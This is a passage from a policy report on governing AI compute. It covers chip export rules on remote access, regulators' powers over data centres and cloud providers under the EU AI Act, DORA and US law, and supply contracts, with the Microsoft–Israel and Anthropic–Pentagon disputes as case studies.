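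The rule covers indirect access, so putting a reseller between the data centre and a Chinese company does not remove the need for a licence. But to identify the user, the data centre would need customer lists from every company in the chain, and each has a commercial reason to keep its list private. A flow-down clause helps only if the companies further down the chain tell the truth.

Licences for selling chips to China already require the buyer to identify and document downstream users, limit resale and prevent unauthorised remote access, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The institute expects verification inside China to be very difficult, since shell companies can hide the real user and the line between civilian and military work is unclear. Verification should be easier in Malaysia or Singapore, where American officials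 and outside auditors are more likely to get access, though shell companies would pose much the same problem there.

### Enforcement and diverted chips

BIS has to enforce the rule in foreign data centres without a register of who holds which chips. It depends heavily on operators to check their customers and apply for licences. It can also pressure host countries, since the rule lists import restrictions and tougher licensing among the possible consequences for governments that tolerate evasion.

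BIS may also have to interpret a rule it did not write. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Stan quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this happen with a BIS rule. This does not affect the rule's validity, but it may slow the agency's answers to questions such as how to add up several customers.

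The record on physical chip exports suggests that customer-identification laws could be hard to enforce. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. If that figure is IT power, it would supply about a million H100s, or nine sites like Horinger.

Nanos and colleagues draw part of their evidence from a gap in trade statistics. China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it sent the server first, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears in China's figures for Taiwan but not in Taiwan's figures for China. Goods from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, which they consider too high for ordinary servers. They put the value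 visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

The statistics are good evidence that expensive servers reached China through third countries, but weaker evidence of how many shipments were illegal. The customs category includes ordinary servers, as Nanos and colleagues acknowledge, and a high price doesn't show whether a shipment had a licence. BIS has reviewed some chip exports to China case by case since January 2026, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), and China can legally import Nvidia's H200. The 1.5-gigawatt estimate also draws on private sources that outsiders can't examine.

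Rented chips never enter China, so they do not appear in its import figures and have to be counted separately. They are easier to police than smuggled chips in one respect, because a data centre stays in one place and its operator keeps billing records. But investigators still have to obtain those records and identify the company behind the account.

### Costs to providers

The rule disrupted business within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Some operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused related loans.

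SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary. At $2.74 an hour each, about 520,000 H100s could be rented for a year with that sum. Operators won't necessarily lose all of it, because delayed contracts may go ahead with a licence, and when chips are scarce an operator can often find another tenant. The operators in most difficulty are probably those that relied on one large Chinese contract to borrow money.

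Some suppliers have also been stricter than the law. BIS allows rentals to Chinese companies below the limit, but *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that some sellers of Nvidia chips now refuse to supply neoclouds that rent any capacity to Chinese firms. A small Chinese research group with a lawful need for 50 GPUs may therefore find it hard to rent them.

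### Two bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act, which would require the location checks described earlier, does not appear to have advanced since the House committee vote in March 2026. It would help BIS find a chip that had left Malaysia, but not identify a Chinese customer using a chip that was still there.

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items through the internet or a cloud service, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The House passed it on 12 January 2026, by 369 votes to 22 according to Gear Live. The Senate had not voted on its version, S. 3519, by the summer, and SemiAnalysis still listed the bill among forthcoming legislation on 4 December.

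The bill could strengthen the November rule in court. Gear Live cites a lawyer's objection that the Commerce Department has traditionally regulated goods in transit, not access to them. BIS tried to avoid this objection by tying its licence to the chip's export or change of use, but a data centre operator could still argue that renting out a machine is not a transfer. Explicit authority from Congress would largely settle the question.

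The Remote Access Security Act could also let BIS control access to chips inside the United States, which the November rule leaves open. American cloud providers would then have to find out which of their customers were foreign and who owned them. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, already advises companies to expect more customer verification and records of individual transactions. Foreign customers could face identity checks similar to those Commerce proposed in 2024.

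## Laws that let public bodies inspect data centres and cloud providers

Officials who doubt what a company tells them need legal powers to check it. Depending on the law, they may demand information, require regular reports, enter premises, set conditions or impose fines. Legislators wrote most of these laws for finance, energy or criminal investigation. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, which deals mostly with the companies that develop AI and barely covers those that supply the chips.

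### Demanding information from a developer

The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP applies to general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents, and keep technical documents that state the compute and time used for training. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

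Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand the technical documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this as the mildest of three escalating powers. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

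If the documents are insufficient, or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts. It may need those experts, because Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began.

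Both articles apply only to "the provider of the general-purpose AI model", which in the Act means the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market. A company that only rents out chips is not a provider, so the Commission cannot use either article to demand its logs. The Commission can question Google about Gemini because Google develops the model as well as running the data centres.

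The Commission could still get some cloud records from the developer. The "additional information" it can request under Article 91 is broad enough to include the developer's own cloud bills. But if the developer left out one cloud company's invoices, the Commission could not use Article 91 to make that company produce its copies.

### Demanding records from a cloud company

American investigators can go directly to the cloud company. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 sets three levels of demand for customers' records:

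| Legal demand | What investigators must show | What they can get |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena, an order to produce documents | That the records are relevant to an authorised investigation | Customer's name and address, connection times, length and type of service, IP addresses, means of payment |
| Court order | Specific facts suggesting that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation | Other records about the customer, probably including detailed hourly usage |
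| Search warrant | Probable cause to believe that the search will find evidence of a crime | Stored content, such as code, training data or a model |

The Act also generally stops cloud companies from voluntarily giving customer records to American authorities, with exceptions such as emergencies and customer consent. It covers computing services offered to the public, so a neocloud that leases a whole cluster to one developer might fall outside it. Investigators could then use an ordinary subpoena.

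Under the CLOUD Act, these demands also cover data stored abroad if it is in the company's "possession, custody, or control". American prosecutors could therefore make Microsoft produce usage logs from a server in Ireland. The Act does not let them enter the Irish building or give them power over a foreign company outside American jurisdiction.

A demand for data may also conflict with local law. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU when this would breach European or national law. Records of accelerator-hours are mostly non-personal data, so an American company with a valid US court order could face contradictory duties, although the Act does not forbid every such disclosure.

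The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, can demand information without suspecting an offence. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to answer questions about partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, and it published its findings a year later. The FTC was studying competition, but its orders show that a US agency can question a developer and its compute provider at the same time and compare their answers.

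### Regular energy reports

The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires annual reports from data centres whose computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts. That is enough power for about 350 H100s, on the assumptions used earlier for satellite estimates. The first reports were due in September 2024, and later ones are due each May. Operators report the capacity of their computing equipment, the energy and water they use, the heat they recover and the data traffic in and out. Sites used only for defence or civil protection are exempt. The Commission publishes totals and keeps individual sites' figures confidential.

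These reports could help a regulator find a large site or notice that one had grown, but they are much less useful for finding a training run. The 16,000 H100s in the earlier example would draw about 23 megawatts and use about 16 gigawatt-hours over 30 days. That is less than 3% of what a 100-megawatt site running at 70% of capacity uses in a year. The reports also do not divide the total by customer or separate training from inference.

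### Entering a data centre

The strongest European powers to enter a cloud company's premises come from financial regulation. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, is meant to keep banks, insurers and markets working when their technology fails. The next section covers the terms it sets for their contracts with cloud companies.

Three EU authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, decide which technology suppliers are critical. *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), from the securities authority, ESMA, explains that they began with registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. They then assessed how important each supplier was and how easily firms could replace it.

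The European Supervisory Authorities announced the first designations under DORA on 18 November 2025. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*, a law firm's summary, counts 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and several data-centre operators. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* also names IBM, Bloomberg, the London Stock Exchange Group, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* adds Deutsche Telekom, Oracle and SAP. The total was still 19 when Katten's *HM Treasury designates four critical third parties to the UK financial system* appeared in July 2026.

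CoreWeave, OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the 2025 list. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, however, regulators signalled that DORA could eventually cover specialist AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026). Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) attributes this to the financial industry's growing dependence on outside technology.

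One of the three authorities acts as "Lead Overseer" for each critical supplier. DORA lets the overseer demand contracts, audit reports and details of subcontractors. Its officials can copy records, question the supplier's representatives, request records of telephone and data traffic, and enter business premises. They can seal rooms or records for as long as the inspection requires. They must normally give reasonable notice of an inspection, but not in an emergency or if notice would defeat the inspection's purpose.

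An inspection may cover all systems, networks and data that are used for financial customers or contribute to serving them. That would include the account and billing software that a cloud company uses for both banks and AI developers, but probably not a separate cluster that a developer had rented for training. The overseer sends its findings to financial supervisors, and DORA's provisions on inspections do not mention the AI Office.

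Outside the EU, the overseer can enter a site only if the company consents and the host country's authority does not object, and it cannot seal anything there. These limits are serious because the largest AI data centres are in the United States. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud providers could be limited even though some of the providers' EU subsidiaries are on the list.

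Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties". The Treasury designates the companies, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) jointly supervise them. The Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026) named the first four, which are the companies through which Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle serve the British market. Supervision began on 13 July 2026. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reported that the Treasury designated five more on 17 November, which brought the total to nine.

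Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, as amended in 2023, British regulators can appoint investigators and demand documents from companies that the Treasury has designated as critical third parties, but they need a warrant to enter premises. They can also commission a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert. FCA (2025) guidance confirms that a company's parent and other members of its group may also have to provide such a report. This could help when the British subsidiary signs the contracts but engineers abroad run the machines. According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), the oversight covers only the resilience of services for British financial firms, so a regulator could investigate an outage at a bank's cloud supplier but not the purpose of a training run.

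### Setting conditions

British financial regulators can order a critical third party to do something or stop doing it, if they consider this necessary or expedient for their objectives. When the order is meant to reduce a threat to the financial system, a company that obeys in good faith is immune from claims for damages. DORA gives regulators weaker powers. The Lead Overseer makes recommendations, and the company has 60 days to accept them or explain why it will not. If the overseer finds the explanation unconvincing, it can publicise the refusal. As a last resort, national supervisors can require banks to suspend their use of the company's service.

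Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk or take a model off the European market, wherever the developer trained the model. When a journalist asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents on 11 September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

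Before a data centre is built, planning authorities can refuse permission or attach conditions on matters such as noise, building size and water use. In England, planning officers may enter land at any reasonable hour to check for a breach. English courts require conditions to serve a planning purpose and relate to the development, so a condition limiting training compute would probably be unlawful.

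Grid rules can apply for as long as a site is connected. Texas's Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, requires new customers that want at least 75 megawatts to disclose their backup generators and any similar connection request elsewhere in the state. Sites connected after 2025 also need equipment that lets the utility reduce their supply in a grid emergency. In December 2025, Ireland's energy regulator decided that new data centres must provide enough generation or storage to match their demand. These conditions can delay a project or make it more expensive, but they are the same whether a site streams films or trains a frontier model.

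### Fines

The AI Act allows the largest fines of these laws. Developers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines apply to developers who give misleading answers under Article 91 or refuse access under Article 92. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the power to impose these fines took effect on 2 August 2026.

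Under DORA, a company must pay a daily penalty if it refuses to provide information, submit to an inspection or report on what it has done about recommendations. It does not have to pay for rejecting a recommendation. The penalty is at most 1% of the company's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. A cloud company with annual turnover of €100 billion could pay up to about €2.7 million a day, or about €500 million in total. The AI Act's maximum fine for a developer of the same size would be €3 billion.

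The chapter of British law on critical third parties does not provide for fines. Regulators can publish a criticism of a company, and they can ban it from serving British financial firms only if the ban would not threaten financial stability. The Treasury designates a company because disruption to its services could threaten that stability, so regulators would rarely be able to ban its most important service.

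### Whether any law requires inspections for AI

No law in force in the EU, Britain or the United States appears to require officials to inspect data centres for the AI work done there. The nearest European provision, in the part of the AI Act on finished AI systems, gives market authorities the powers of EU product-safety law, including entry to a seller's business premises. Those premises could conceivably include a data centre, but the authorities would be there to check a product. The rules for the main group of high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027.

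California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, and the largest must publish their safety plans. The law does not provide for inspections of data centres. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers.

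*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found in April 2026 that the EU, American and British approaches all relied on compute figures reported by developers, with no independent technical way to check them. The Commission's enforcement powers have since taken effect, but they add legal demands on developers without adding any measurement of compute at data centres.

| Law | Designed for | Must a compute provider comply? | Can officials enter a data centre? |
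|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | AI | Only if it also develops such a model | No |
| DORA | Finance | Yes, if designated | Yes, for systems that serve financial firms |
| UK critical third parties regime | Finance | Yes, if designated | Yes, with a warrant |
| EU energy reporting | Energy | Yes, if it operates a large enough site | The duty is to report |
| Stored Communications Act and CLOUD Act | Criminal investigation | Yes, if under US jurisdiction | They cover records, not entry |

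### A suspected training run

Suppose the developer in the earlier example rents its 16,000 H100s from an American cloud company at a data centre in Sweden. It sells the resulting model in the EU without notifying the Commission that training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. An employee then reports the run through the AI Office's whistleblower channel.

| Record | Held by | Power to obtain it | Main limit |
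|---|---|---|---|
| Declared compute, training logs and copies of cloud bills | Developer | AI Act, Article 91 | The suspect supplies the evidence |
| Access to the finished model | Developer | AI Act, Article 92 | Testing a model does not reveal how much compute went into it |
| Original usage and allocation logs | Cloud company | US subpoena or court order | Usually needs a suspected American offence |
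| The site's annual energy use | Data-centre operator | EU energy reporting | Gives no figures for individual customers |
| Logs of systems that serve banks | Cloud company | DORA, if it is designated | Only for financial supervision |

The AI Office would start with the developer. The bills alone would not show whether this run crossed the threshold, because that depends on its utilisation. The office would also need the training logs, or the size of the model and its training data. The cloud company's allocation logs would be the best check on the developer's answers, but the AI Office could only ask for them. The company might refuse because it has promised its customer confidentiality.

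American prosecutors could obtain those logs from Sweden under the CLOUD Act, but would first need grounds for an investigation. Federal law no longer imposes a general duty to report large training runs, and this run is below California's threshold. Evidence of fraud or an export violation could justify a demand, but a failure to notify the European Commission would not.

Moving the cluster to Texas would change little under the AI Act, which applies to models sold in the EU wherever developers train them. The site would no longer appear in the EU's energy reports. The AI Office would lose its authority if the developer kept the model off the European market and used it only inside its American offices, even if the training run were ten times larger.

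Foreign-owned clusters outside both the EU and the United States are the hardest case. At the Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates, G42 owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. An American court could order OpenAI to produce its own records, but it could order G42 to do the same only if G42 had sufficient ties to the United States. Otherwise, investigators would have to ask the Emirati authorities for help.

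## How contracts bind the owners, operators and users of AI infrastructure

A company beyond a regulator's reach may still owe duties under a contract. G42, for example, could have promised OpenAI the usage logs from their site in the United Arab Emirates, regardless of whether an American court could order G42 to hand them over. But a contract normally binds only those who sign it. A chip maker's condition affects the user of an AI system only if every company in between passes it on in its own contracts.

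| Agreement | Parties | What the supplier can usually demand | What the customer can usually demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sale | Chip maker or reseller, and chip owner | Payment, respect for export law, sometimes the names of users | Delivery of working chips |
| Data-centre lease | Landlord and operator | Rent for the whole term, insurance, upkeep | Space, access, a power connection |
| Power supply | Utility and site | Minimum payments, lower demand in an emergency | Electricity up to an agreed limit |
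| Cloud agreement | Compute provider and AI developer | Payment, lawful use, compliance by the developer's own users | Capacity, security measures |
| Model terms | Developer and business customer | Respect for a usage policy | Access to the model |
| End-user terms | App company and user | Lawful use, honest account details | The service described |

### Chip sales and Nvidia's demand for customer lists

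A manufacturer usually has little say over its products once it has sold them. Nvidia has more than most because buyers want more chips than it can supply, so a neocloud that ignores its wishes may wait longer for the next delivery.

Nvidia tightened its conditions during 2026, largely to keep Chinese companies from getting its chips. In July, *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had cut its list of approved Asian buyers by more than half. Cloud providers must also join a monitoring programme to become official partners, according to a report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Data-centre partners must sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms, according to an early November report, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026).

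Later that month The Information reported that neoclouds must give Nvidia a list of their customers, with the capacity each one needs, before it allocates them any chips. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, summarises the report and adds that Nvidia can take chips back if the data centre meant for them falls behind schedule. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirements, which may be contract terms or only conditions for being allocated chips.

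If the report is right, Nvidia is recording who rents many of the world's accelerators, information that BIS lacks. But the record could name a reseller instead of the real user, and a list drawn up before delivery would not show who rented the chips two years later. The reported right to take chips back applies when construction is late, not when the chips are misused.

### Leases and electricity

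A landlord's main interest in a lease is the rent. Measured AI's newsletter article *Neoclouds* describes a lease in West Texas between Ionic, the landlord, and the neocloud Nscale. The lease is "triple-net", meaning that the tenant pays the taxes, insurance and maintenance as well as the rent. Nscale also pays the construction costs. Nvidia guaranteed the first five years of rent, up to $860.3 million, in return for warrants, which are rights to buy Nscale's shares. If Nscale becomes insolvent, its main customer, Microsoft, may take over the lease within 30 days.

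This last term, called a step-in right, lets Microsoft keep its computing capacity when the company between it and the landlord fails. A government could ask for a similar right over a data centre that runs essential public services, though it would then have to pay the rent.

Electricity suppliers also want guaranteed income. In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator approved terms that require new data centres above 25 megawatts served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they asked for, for up to 12 years. A 100-megawatt site that drew only 40 megawatts would pay for 85. The supplier can cut off a site that does not pay, but it has no commercial reason to ask which models run there.

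### What a cloud agreement lets each side do

The cloud agreement is usually the first contract in the chain to deal with how a customer uses the chips. Amazon's acceptable use policy for AWS forbids using the service "for any illegal or fraudulent activity", among other things. The AWS customer agreement also includes a term that works as a flow-down clause by making each customer responsible for its own users' compliance.

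If AWS determines that a customer has broken the agreement or created a security risk, it can suspend the account "immediately upon notice". AWS does not have to prove the breach in court first, and the customer still owes charges from the suspension period. AWS can also end the agreement without a reason on 30 days' notice. Microsoft's published terms are less strict, allowing it to suspend a service for misuse "only to the extent reasonably necessary". These are standard terms, and a developer that rents a whole cluster for years can negotiate its own.

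AWS promises "reasonable and appropriate measures" to help customers secure their data. It also promises not to look at customers' content except to provide the service or obey the law. AWS can therefore give investigators data under a valid court order without breaking this promise, but it may break it by handing over data at an official's informal request.

Audit clauses in standard terms mostly protect the supplier's income. Microsoft's customer agreement requires customers to keep records of the Microsoft products they use and lets the company verify compliance on 30 days' notice, which helps it find software that customers haven't paid for. A customer that wants to check its cloud supplier usually gets a report by the supplier's own auditor instead of a visit to the data centre.

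Liability caps limit how much a party must pay for a mistake or misconduct. AWS generally limits a customer's claim to what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. A developer that had spent $32 million on a month's training could recover at most $32 million if AWS wrongly stopped the run, even if the delay lost it a year's lead over its rivals. The cap does not bind an outsider harmed by the finished model, but that person would have to sue under general law rather than the contract.

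### Model terms and end users

Developers add their own conditions. Since September 2025, Anthropic's terms have barred companies that are more than half owned by companies headquartered in places it does not serve, such as China. The November export rule depends instead on where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. If several Chinese companies together own 60% of a Singapore company that has no parent, the Singapore company might lawfully rent H100s in Malaysia but be unable to buy access to Claude.

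Suppose someone uses a shopping app's chatbot to write malware. The app company can identify the user's account and close it. The AI model's developer probably sees only the app company's account, so it can refuse the malware requests or tell the app company to act. The cloud operator's contract is with the developer, so its remedy would be to suspend some or all of the developer's service, which would be out of proportion to one user's misuse. The companies nearest the user can respond most precisely, while the cloud operator can stop much more but usually knows less about what happened.

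### Minimum payments and reluctance to cut off a customer

Large cloud contracts often have a take-or-pay clause, under which the customer pays for a minimum amount of capacity even if it uses less. CoreWeave's 2025 share prospectus reported that take-or-pay contracts brought in 96% of the company's revenue in 2024. Microsoft accounted for 62% of that year's revenue.

Take-or-pay protects a provider when the customer no longer wants the service, but it is less dependable when the provider ends the service itself. Suppose a neocloud rents 16,000 H100s to a developer for four years at $2.35 an hour each, or about $329 million a year. After one year, the neocloud finds what it considers a serious breach of its acceptable use policy and ends the contract, with $988 million in payments remaining.

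| What happens next | Revenue the neocloud loses |
|---|---|
| The developer admits the breach and pays the full minimum | None |
| The developer refuses to pay, and a new customer takes the chips after three months at the same price | $82 million |
| The same, but the new customer pays 20% less | $264 million |
| Nobody else rents the chips | $988 million |

The neocloud may also have borrowed against the contract, and it would still have to pay its lenders. If a court decided there had been no breach, the neocloud could owe damages as well. With uncertain evidence and one dominant customer, its managers would have good reason to send a warning letter and leave the chips running. They would worry less when chips are scarce, as in 2026, because a replacement customer is easier to find.

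Some contracts are large enough to put the provider at risk. Structure Research discusses a deal reported in 2025, in which OpenAI would pay Oracle about $300 billion over five years. The average of $60 billion a year is more than Oracle's revenue of about $57 billion in the financial year before the deal. Oracle seems very unlikely to end that contract over a disputed breach unless a government orders it to.

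Nvidia's guarantees may reduce a neocloud's dependence on one customer. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* (2026) explains that Nvidia promises some neoclouds a minimum revenue for their capacity and takes a share of what they earn above it. CoreWeave disclosed in September 2025 that Nvidia had agreed to buy its unsold capacity until April 2032, in a deal initially worth $6.3 billion. If such a guarantee also covers capacity left empty by a suspended customer, the neocloud can afford to enforce its contract with that customer.

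But the neocloud then depends on Nvidia. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* likens Nvidia to a central bank for its customers. According to Faisal, up to $32 billion of Nvidia's purchasing commitments take effect only if the neocloud secures financing, installs the equipment and gets Nvidia's approval.

Accounts of the other conditions conflict. SemiAnalysis says neoclouds in the guarantee programme can rent to any other customer. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* cites a report that they could lease the chips only to customers Nvidia had approved. The Next Web (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, says Nvidia halted some transactions in August after its staff raised antitrust concerns and partners objected to the conditions. Nvidia says the programme continues. Without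 seeing the contracts, outsiders can't tell which account is right, or whether both are right about different deals.

### Microsoft and an Israeli defence unit

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store Palestinians' phone calls collected through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft (2025) said on 15 August that its standard terms of service prohibit this kind of use. It hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, with help from a technical consultant.

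On 25 September, while the review was still under way, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had "ceased and disabled" a set of services to a unit within Israel's defence ministry (Smith 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). These included specific cloud storage and AI services (Crouse 2025, *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry's Azure Access After Surveillance Report*). Microsoft did not end its whole relationship with the ministry.

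By then the review had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's story. Capacity's *Microsoft cuts cloud and AI services to Israeli military unit* (2025) notes that Microsoft found this evidence in its own business records, without looking at the customer's content. The records showed, among other things, how much Azure storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands. The case is good evidence that a provider can enforce an acceptable use policy from records it already holds. It gives less reason to expect that a provider will look for breaches unprompted, since Microsoft acted only after journalists had published the details.

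The suspension could not stop the surveillance programme either. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* reproduces the Guardian's report that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's questions.

The longer-term change was inside Microsoft, which announced in June 2026 that it would vet contracts with security agencies around the world more strictly and give staff new ways to report concerns, according to the Israeli news report *אחרי הסערה סביב צה"ל ו-8200* (אדלסון, 2026).

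### Anthropic and the US defence department

Unlike Microsoft, Anthropic could not switch off the services in dispute when it disagreed with the US defence department. The department had used a special version of Claude through partner companies since March 2025. Those partners accepted a usage policy that allowed some intelligence work and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

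The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes the policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not change the model or shut it down once the department was using it. It also could not see the department's prompts, so even a flagrant breach might have stayed secret.

In autumn 2025 the department demanded a new contract term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons, arguing partly that Claude was not reliable enough for such work. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

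Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. In an internal memorandum, the department then told officials to write the ban on Anthropic's products into "all current and future contracts" with defence suppliers. This flow-down clause was meant to push Anthropic out of other companies' products.

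Anthropic (2026) explains in a court brief that it challenged the designations in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the law Hegseth cited did not let him ban contractors from unrelated business with the company. She accepted that the department may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

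On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the contract allowed. But Judge Lin had found no articulable basis for believing the company would sabotage its model.

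On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was continuing in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed similar rulings before.

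The department's supporters argue that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations the military carries out. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses". This is a serious argument about democratic authority, but the law may not yet cover what AI makes possible, which was Anthropic's stated concern about surveillance. In practice, the contract could preserve the two limits only while both sides preferred it to no deal.

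### Who can enforce the terms, and who writes them

The people with the most at stake in these disputes had no contractual rights. A Palestinian whose calls were stored on Azure could not make Microsoft enforce its terms, and an American worried about surveillance could not enforce Anthropic's terms. AWS's customer agreement expressly rules out rights for third parties. A company can decide to overlook a breach, and people outside the contract normally cannot challenge that decision.

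Outsiders often can't read the terms. American companies listed on a stock exchange must file their most important contracts with the securities regulator, while private companies don't have to. Listed companies may also black out terms that they treat as confidential and are not material to investors. A clause about inspecting workloads could matter a great deal to the public without affecting the share price.

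The side with more bargaining power usually sets the contract's terms. Nvidia can impose conditions on a small neocloud, AWS on a small customer, and a government on a cloud company. The Guardian reported in October 2025, based on leaked documents, that Israel's cloud contract with Google and Amazon forbids the companies to suspend Israel's access even if it breaks their standard terms. If the report is right, moving from Microsoft to Amazon would give the military unit a supplier with less power to cut it off.

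Cloud companies have also invested in the developers they would have to police. A 2025 FTC staff report found that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had acquired equity or revenue-sharing rights in their partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. The developers had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services. A provider that suspends such a developer loses revenue and damages its own investment.

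Competition creates the opposite temptation. Google has invested in Anthropic, rents chips to it and competes with it through Gemini. If Google had to inspect Anthropic's workloads, it could learn a rival's plans or enforce the rules more strictly against Anthropic than against its own researchers. Heim and colleagues acknowledge the inquiries into these partnerships, but expect their proposed duties to have a limited effect on competition because they would apply only to the largest providers and customers. That is reassuring for small companies, but the conflicts of interest are greatest among the large ones.

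### Terms required by law

Legislators can make some of these terms mandatory. Under DORA, a bank's contract with a technology supplier must state where the supplier will provide the service and process the data, and must require the supplier to cooperate with the bank's regulators. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the bank, its chosen auditor and its regulator "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit", and provide for an orderly exit with enough time to move to another supplier.

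These rights do not depend on the bank's bargaining power, so a small bank can insist on a clause that Amazon might otherwise refuse. The public can also read the minimum terms in the law, even if the contract stays secret.

DORA requires customers such as banks to check their suppliers, which they have reason to do because they want those suppliers to be reliable. Compute governance would have the supplier check the customer, and neither may want to find a breach. A comparable law for AI would therefore need to give the regulator a direct right to the records. It could require every contract for a large cluster to let the provider disclose allocation logs to the regulator. In the Swedish example, the cloud company could then answer the AI Office without breaching confidentiality. The law could also protect the provider from liability for damages when it suspends a customer on a regulator's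 order.

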